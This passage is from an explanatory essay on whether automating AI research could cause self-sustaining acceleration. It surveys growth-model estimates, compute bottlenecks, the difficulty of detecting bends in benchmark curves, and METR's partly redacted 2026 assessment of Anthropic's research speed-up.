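In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how progress would accelerate under the higher estimates. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

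A λ of 1.40 is strange, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Most models use a λ of at most 1, on the assumption that researchers get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. This would still be Scenario 3, but there would be an extra half-year to notice it.

Chan and colleagues also explain why the true r could be higher or lower. Some past progress may have come from extra chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out progress made after a model's initial training, such as better tools, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish in a field, which could bias the result in either direction. Economists have tested equations of this kind mostly on technologies that improved by a few percent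 a year, so nobody knows whether they hold when research effort grows a hundredfold.

Tadepalli has a more basic objection to using one number. The standard equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher, but Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

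Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the AI workforce doesn't grow. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, and each has its own ratio that must be above 1.

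The efficiency ratio is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Software accounts for about 46 percent of that growth. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. This gives a ratio of 3.45, far above the threshold.

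Both ratios were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a sturdier result. A company could therefore automate nearly all its research tasks and still end up in Scenario 4 because the cost of running its AI researchers wasn't falling fast enough. On the central estimate, an efficiency ratio about 6 percent lower would prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

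The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it can't describe full automation. In the model, an AI with better research judgement than any human would count only as more efficient, although better judgement is the main source of acceleration in *AI 2027*.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They draw AI development as a diagram in which arrows connect each input to what it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1 percent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add up the strengths of all the loops through which better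 algorithms affect the search for further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1.

In Jones's equation with AI labour, one loop has strength 1 − β because existing progress makes new ideas harder to find, and the other has strength λ because more efficient software supplies more labour. These strengths add up to p, so the rule extends the same threshold to cases with more steps, such as when better algorithms produce a more capable model, which then helps people find better algorithms.

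To apply it, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. In past data, tripling effective compute adds about 7 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 7-point gain must triple research effort, so each point must make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

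They estimate that the real gain has been about 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped software engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported comes to 9 percent for each of those points. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.9. The loop is therefore a little over half as strong as it needs to be, a much smaller gap than the five- to tenfold shortfall Naam estimated. This also fits Scenario 2, in which AI's help adds to progress but companies still have to keep adding people and chips.

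This calculation is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure is for Mythos Preview, while the 16-point figure is for Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure also covers only people's work, and research needs chips for experiments as well. These problems suggest that the true gain is below 9 percent.

But an average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first 8 points multiplied researchers' productivity by 1.15 and the next 8 multiplied it by a further 3.5. The average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but the gain over the second half would be about 17 percent per point, enough for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has in fact been rising.

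The threshold is uncertain too. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of initial training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold annual growth across all of AI development. If that figure is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, which is below their own estimate of 9 percent. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore gives some reason to think the loop was too weak in the period it covers, but we can't use it to predict how much longer that will last.

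Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one. Making that part 100 times cheaper only about halves the total cost, and further gains there make almost no difference. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". In a METR experiment they describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human researchers could keep finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent. If this is typical, the curve would bend upwards and then flatten again, which is closer to Scenario 4 than to Scenario 3.

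Progress could also accelerate in AI research alone, because many other abilities depend on data that is slow to collect. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Training efficiency might then follow Scenario 3 while economic output still followed Scenario 2.

### Why faster than exponential need not mean infinite

If p stays above 1 in Jones's equation, A becomes infinite on a particular date, so its curve has a vertical asymptote there. Physical limits would keep A finite in practice, but Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the asymptote can disappear even without such limits.

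In the equation, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. If this cycle always takes six months, only four cycles fit into two years. The first might multiply AI's capability by ten, the second by a hundred and the third by a thousand. That growth is faster than exponential, but it has no asymptote because capability is still finite after any finite number of cycles.

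An asymptote requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. If they take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time, they all fit into two years. If they take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, following the pattern 12/n, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. When the cycles shrink fast enough, even adding the same small amount in each one produces an asymptote.

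Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes the model good at research, and better initial training takes months. If cycles shorten until they reach a minimum length, progress may move from one exponential to a much steeper one. For example, if capability doubles with every cycle and the cycle shrinks from a year to a month, annual growth rises from twofold to about 4,000-fold.

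Scenario 3 therefore remains possible under Ord's result, but there is a limit to how sharply progress can accelerate. The outcome depends on how short a cycle can be in practice. If the shortest practical cycle takes several months, the acceleration could be gradual enough to look like Scenario 2 for some time. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long their cycles take.

This also makes it harder to recognise an explosion from early data. If monthly growth rises from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, fitting Jones's equation would predict an approaching asymptote, but growth could keep rising by ten percentage points every month without reaching one. Short-term measurements are still evidence of acceleration, but they can't show where it will end. If p is close to 1, small errors in measuring capability can also reverse the conclusion.

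### Whether labour can replace experiments

So far, we have considered computing power only for running AI researchers, but their experiments need it too. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the threshold depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

If σ is above 1, a large enough workforce can make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully, but p must still be above 1 for progress to accelerate. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

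If σ is exactly 1, λ must be multiplied by labour's share of research effort before it is compared with β. Suppose labour and computing power each have a share of one half, λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so r is 1.25. The old condition holds because 1 is greater than 0.8, but the new one fails because half of λ is 0.5, which is less than 0.8.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this, they estimate that σ is 2.58, which means that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

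They then allowed for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments. Computing power became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so fast that experiments of similar size became more expensive. With this change, the estimate falls to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

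The first result keeps Scenario 3 possible. The second would prevent it while the supply of chips is fixed. If the supply grew, the pace of progress would depend on that growth, as in Scenario 2 or 4. The second result also weakens Eth and Davidson's argument that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Better software also makes the largest training runs more efficient, so an experiment that has to be a fixed fraction of their size still needs the same share of the chips. Researchers could still learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many tests as it could at full size, but to remove the ceiling it would have to keep finding ways to rely on even smaller ones.

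Neither estimate is conclusive. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu applied OpenAI's 2024 split of computing power between research and training to every company and year, so the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. That is just below the threshold of 1, but too close to it to show which side the true value is on.

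### When better algorithms need more chips

Better algorithms may also bring much benefit only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues tested many innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models and found only modest gains. They also trained transformers and the older LSTM design at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continues up to the computing power that notable models typically used in 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to about 350 times.

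Together, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over those eleven years. The two improvements that depend on scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, make up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6, or roughly 9 percent a year.

If the supply of chips were fixed and only this last part continued, Tadepalli's efficiency ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1. Adding Gundlach and colleagues' rough figures for better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens would raise it to about 0.3. Either value is far too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Automated researchers would still be useful, but the gains would depend on more chips, as in Scenario 2.

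These figures depend heavily on extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while leading models have many billions. The work also stops at 2023, before companies made most of their gains from training models to reason and use tools.

The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the pattern. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale and little reason to look for ones that save computing power at small scale. With a fixed supply of chips, their AI researchers could look for the second kind instead, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. If there are many, Scenario 3 is still possible without more chips, and past data would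 show little sign of it because hardly anyone with a large research budget was looking for them.

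## How a smooth curve can hide a change

Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how strong the feedback loop is, but most people judge progress by a capability curve. The loop can pass its threshold years before the curve visibly bends, and even a real bend takes time to distinguish from the scatter between models. The measure can also hide a bend or create a false one. We can roughly estimate how long Scenario 3 could look like Scenario 2.

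### Feedback that grows before it shows

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the feedback loop with a delay for developing each new system, and compares the gain from AI's help with the growing difficulty of research:

R = realised feedback gain / rate at which research gets harder

The realised gain is the part of AI's help that remains after the whole development process. If AI could make research 20 percent more productive but only half of that benefit remains after human review and testing, the realised gain is 10 percent. R is closely related to the returns to research, r, and the two are equal in Jones's equation if AI does all the research and we measure capability by the logarithm of software efficiency.

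Suppose a lucky discovery puts a company's AI slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If R is below 1, the lead shrinks over time. If R is above 1, the lead grows, and when R is close to 1 its yearly growth rate is about

v × h × (R − 1) / (1 + v × h × R × τ)

Here v is how fast capability is rising, h is how much harder research gets with each unit of capability (Burtsev writes it as σ), and τ (tau) is the length of the development cycle in years. The product v × h is therefore the yearly rate at which research gets harder.

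In Burtsev's reference case, v × h starts at 0.083, or about 8 percent a year, and a cycle takes half a year. If R is 1.2, the lead grows by

0.083 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.083 × 1.2 × 0.5) = 0.016

or 1.6 percent a year, and takes about 44 years to double. More money or more researchers would speed this up, but only to a point, because no improvement can return as a better research tool in less than one cycle. The growth rate can never exceed ln R / τ, which is 0.36 in this example. At that limit every cycle multiplies the lead by 1.2, and the lead doubles in 1.9 years.

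The slow case assumes that, without self-improvement, AGI would arrive in 2050. Software efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year, and if research gets harder in the same proportion, v × h is about 1.1. The table shows the results of Burtsev's full equation for all three cases.

| Yearly rate at which research gets harder (v × h) | Time for a lead to double if R is 1.2 | Time for a lead to double if R is 2 |
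|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 44 years | 9 years |
| 1.1 | 5 years | 15 months |
| No limit | 1.9 years | 6 months |

So even at today's pace, a loop that has only just passed its threshold could go unnoticed for years, though one well past it would be much easier to notice.

Fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1 either. A bigger research budget brings both improvements and harder problems sooner, so R stays the same. Finding R requires measuring how much each generation of AI helps to build the next.

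Burtsev also simulates whole trajectories on a scale where today's capability is 0, AGI is 0.5, superintelligence is 0.8 and the limit of the current research paradigm is 1. Only the strength of AI's feedback changes between scenarios.

| Burtsev's scenario | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RSI | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
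| Weak supercriticality | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

"Supercritical" means that R is above 1. In the weak case, R starts at 0.75, rises just above 1 when capability is about a tenth of the way to the limit, and falls below 1 again at about three-tenths, well before AGI. This period need not look like a takeoff. Yet superintelligence arrives 71 years earlier than it would without RSI, because the capability gained in those years keeps helping research after R has fallen. Even in the smooth case, where R never comes near 1, feedback makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier.

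These parameters are illustrative. Burtsev based the 24 years loosely on expert surveys. Nobody has measured the feedback strengths, so he chose values that produce different kinds of trajectory. The dates are not forecasts, but the events in the weak case could happen in the same order over a much shorter period.

The loop can also be hard to see because it runs through several companies. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's published work, shared tools and departing staff. An auditor who studied either company's internal loop would find it well below the threshold, but together the companies have an R of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three companies that are each below the threshold share enough to get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three companies that share less take 6.1 years, even though they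 put more effort into research and have shorter cycles.

A hardware shortage can also hide the loop, just as slower growth in computing power can offset faster algorithms. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the supply grows by about 28 percent a year. If the supply when AGI arrives is eight times what AGI needs, hardware never limits progress in the weak scenario. If the supply is only twice what AGI needs, chips run short before superintelligence, and the AI that companies can run falls behind what their software would allow.

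### Too few models to show a bend

Once the curve does bend, an observer has to recognise the change from a handful of models. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year and begins to rise by 20. A new model arrives every two months, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 4 points. To make the task easier, assume that the observer already knows the old slope and the date of the change, and only has to fit a straight line through the models released since then. The standard error of the new slope is

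4 / √(sum of squared gaps between each release date and the average date)

with the gaps in years. Counting a model released on the day of the change, there are four models after six months. The error is then about 10.7 points a year, which is larger than the change itself.

| Time since the change | Models | Error in the new slope, points a year | Change divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 10.7 | 0.9 |
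| 8 months | 5 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 months | 6 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 7 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 18 months | 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The usual rule of thumb is that a change should be at least twice its error before anyone relies on it. Reaching that threshold takes about a year here, and would take longer if the observer also had to estimate the old slope and the date of the change.

Real scores can be less scattered. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, lists 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, or about one every two months. All are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Their scores rise by about 14 points a year and scatter around that trend by about 1.2 points. With so little scatter, a growth rate estimated from six months of scores would have an error of about 3 points a year. A jump from 14 points a year to 28 would be obvious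 by then, but a rise to 17 could easily pass unnoticed. Counting only records also makes progress look smoother than it is, because disappointing models rarely set records, so most are left out.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how quickly an automated method could detect a sudden acceleration in simulated scores. The method fits two straight lines, chooses the date where they meet, and reports an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months when the acceleration affected every model.

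That is much better than a year, but the method also raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations where nothing had changed. If progress doubled in one period out of ten and the method caught it every time, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be genuine. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Eight times as much noise made detection take about four times as long, while the method found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

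When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores, it placed a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. This was just below their twofold threshold, so the method would not have flagged what Epoch AI now describes as a 90 percent acceleration. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations might be more continuous than the single break the method looks for. AI that takes over research task by task would probably produce a gradual acceleration of this kind.

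Sparse data also make it hard to tell what shape the curve has. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of curve to METR's "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. All four curves fit the past data equally well but give different forecasts. If time horizons keep growing at a constant rate, they should reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. If the growth rate is itself rising, they should reach 125 years between July 2028 and March 2032.

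A single new model is even harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model was on trend on one chart of ECI scores, but on Anthropic's own chart it seemed to represent six months of progress in two months. A commenter pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, but that one showed them converted for comparison with other companies' models. Anthropic had been behind, so a model that only caught up with the industry would look like an acceleration compared with Anthropic's earlier models.

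Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up, or an unusually large training run. The model's price was about five times higher, which suggests it was about five times larger. Anthropic could not keep increasing model size at that rate. But Todd could not rule out that AI was already speeding up the company's research.

### Scales, ceilings and changing tests

Whether a curve bends also depends on its scale. Time horizons that double every four months form a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a steep curve on an ordinary one. Ho and colleagues convert their capability scores into time horizons with an exponential formula, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year becomes a 7.6-fold yearly increase in horizon. The two scales describe the same progress, and neither is the only correct one.

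Time horizons use familiar units, but equal multiples may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI too, but difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

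A straight line can therefore hide an acceleration. If horizons grew tenfold in one year, from 3 minutes to 30, and tenfold again in the next, the chart would show steady progress, but measured by the difficulty of the tasks, AI would have improved much more in the second year. Nguyen and Fithian argue that the same growth rate can represent different amounts of improvement at different horizon lengths. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

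A more familiar problem is that a benchmark's ceiling can hide faster progress. Scores on a typical benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, because no model can score above 100 percent. On a standard curve of this kind, one unit of extra capability raises a score from 50 to 73 percent, and two units raise it to 88 percent. Starting from 95 percent, one unit raises it to 98 and two raise it to 99. Doubling the pace of progress therefore adds 15 points in the first case but only about 1 in the second, and errors in the test questions can easily obscure a difference that small.

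METR's tasks have run into this ceiling. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even its expanded set as nearly saturated. A January note by METR (2026) on the limits of time horizons put the usual margin of error at about a factor of 2 in each direction, and larger for the newest models. Its author had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals more than three months of progress.

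The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. METR's November update includes much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

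New tasks give models room to improve, but they can also change the measured trend. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Horizons now seemed to grow about 17-fold a year instead of 10-fold, although the models had not changed. The doubling time over the whole period since GPT-2 stayed at 196 days, so the revision made the recent acceleration look sharper.

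Errors in the human times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for people who failed a task and for tasks that few people had tried. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by at most 10 percent. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. The doubling time would change if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

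No set of tasks covers everything, either. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so an index can bend because its designers include more of the work at which AI is improving fastest. Progress on real work may also differ from progress on benchmarks. Naam reports that the horizon OpenAI measured in its own research grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. People who rely on benchmarks could therefore see a bend that has not yet appeared in the research AI is supposed to speed up.

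### Bends that self-improvement did not cause

The opposite mistake is to treat every bend as a sign of RSI. METR's time horizons, for example, have doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven before. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold.

That analysis mostly credits increased spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had been spending very little on it, so they could multiply that spending quickly at little cost. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of the computing power used in training, a tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the total. Once it accounts for half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. This growth can't last, and the analysis predicted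 that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

Even a temporary acceleration would leave a lasting gain. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend. If the old growth rate then returned, AI would stay about two years ahead of that trend, but the acceleration could not be detected from the current growth rate alone.

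The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The report doesn't establish what caused the earlier bend in the curve. The boost from reinforcement learning could have faded just as AI began to speed up research, and the curve might not show when one replaced the other.

The analysis and its commenters also consider other explanations. Companies may have let models use more computation on each answer, which soon becomes expensive. METR's tasks are mostly coding, which companies have tried especially hard to improve. The newest estimates may also be noisy. One commenter looked at the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time instead of half, and saw a surge from reinforcement learning followed by a return to the old slope after OpenAI's o3 model. Another wanted more data before calling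 it a trend.

Timing is the best evidence against RSI as the cause of the 2024 bend in the ECI. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. AI's help with research can therefore explain little of that bend, although it could still explain a later one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also points to new training methods. It compares eight kinds of curve on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicts scores not used to fit it. Three of the measures show an acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fits all three best. Reasoning models begin with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as the others, but several smoothly accelerating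 curves fit the data almost as well.

The fourth measure, an index based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, shows no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks companies have used for reinforcement learning, so we would expect no acceleration there if the new training had caused the bend. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so we could have missed a modest change.

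More frequent releases can also look like an acceleration, and Epoch AI checked that they did not explain its results. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 12 points a year. If the company releases a model every six months, the latest public model is on average three months old, and so 3 points behind the best internal one. With monthly releases, the average gap is half a point. During the switch, the public curve would rise an extra 2.5 points even though research had not sped up. A company that doesn't release its best models can similarly hide a real acceleration.

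A bend in the curve that RSI did not cause can still make an intelligence explosion more likely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that part of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If so, each unit of effort brings more progress than he had assumed, which strengthens one link in the feedback loop. In his view, the less of the acceleration people attribute to AI's help, the more they must attribute to progress getting easier.

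*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, December 2025) argued that "no inflection point" had appeared that would indicate self-accelerating improvement, but scale and saturation had both misled El Louadi. One of the paper's charts shows smooth progress from 2012 to 2025, but El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in computing power and a known scaling law. The calculation left out better algorithms, so they could not have bent the line.

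The other chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 despite much higher spending. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so a model that already scores above 84 percent cannot gain another 16.1 points.

El Louadi's argument about the cause was stronger, because the ECI had already bent in 2024, too early for AI's help with research to explain it. Later evidence has superseded that part of the argument too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the recent speed-up there to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

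## What was measured between 2024 and 2026

Most evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research comes from the companies doing the research. The main exception is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and required the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

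Mowshowitz quotes METR's longer list of what Anthropic offered, which included scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. But METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

### Twice the old pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

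The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two.

The interval understates the uncertainty. When METR made other choices in its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, that error may account for part of the apparent acceleration.

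METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). This matches the figure in the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

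### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, though METR could disclose the removals. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

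Readers can see the AECI scores, but not why METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says those reasons were redacted, and Mowshowitz says the same of the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement about the cause and the bottlenecks, which are what we would most need to know about to tell Scenario 2 from the start of Scenario 3.

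In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI's help was significant but had not yet doubled the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

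Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing also gives some reason for caution, because investors might well like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's public statement in August made the acceleration sound smaller than its private one did, which we would not expect from a company trying to impress investors. The share sale is therefore a better reason to want the hidden evidence published than to assume that METR's estimate is too high.

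### Released and unreleased models

METR added scores for unreleased models, and these kept rising faster than the old trend. The estimated acceleration went from about 1.7 times, in a document Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. The scores of Anthropic's public models alone could also be explained by a single large jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that explanation but considered it a valid claim until METR added the unreleased models.

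A one-time jump in AECI and a lasting increase in its growth rate can look much the same for a year. On METR's chart, AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. A sudden gain of 14 points followed by growth at the old pace would also add up to 29 points after a year. In the second year, AECI would rise by only 15 points if there had been a one-time jump, but by another 29 if the growth rate had increased.

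METR's chart may show both a jump and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. That would mean about 25 points in the second year. When the user allowed ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model, the slope rose to 1.69 times the old one.

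The estimated rate of improvement also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's models other than Mythos appear to gain 34.8 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. This difference can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects the smaller models are catching up partly by learning from Mythos's answers.

The unreleased models are evidence against a jump with no acceleration afterwards, but there are only a few of them. Two have the same dates as public models and differ from them by less than 2 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay thinks these two are versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, in which case they add little independent evidence. dprkay tentatively estimates that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only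 recently.

### A late arrival of reasoning models?

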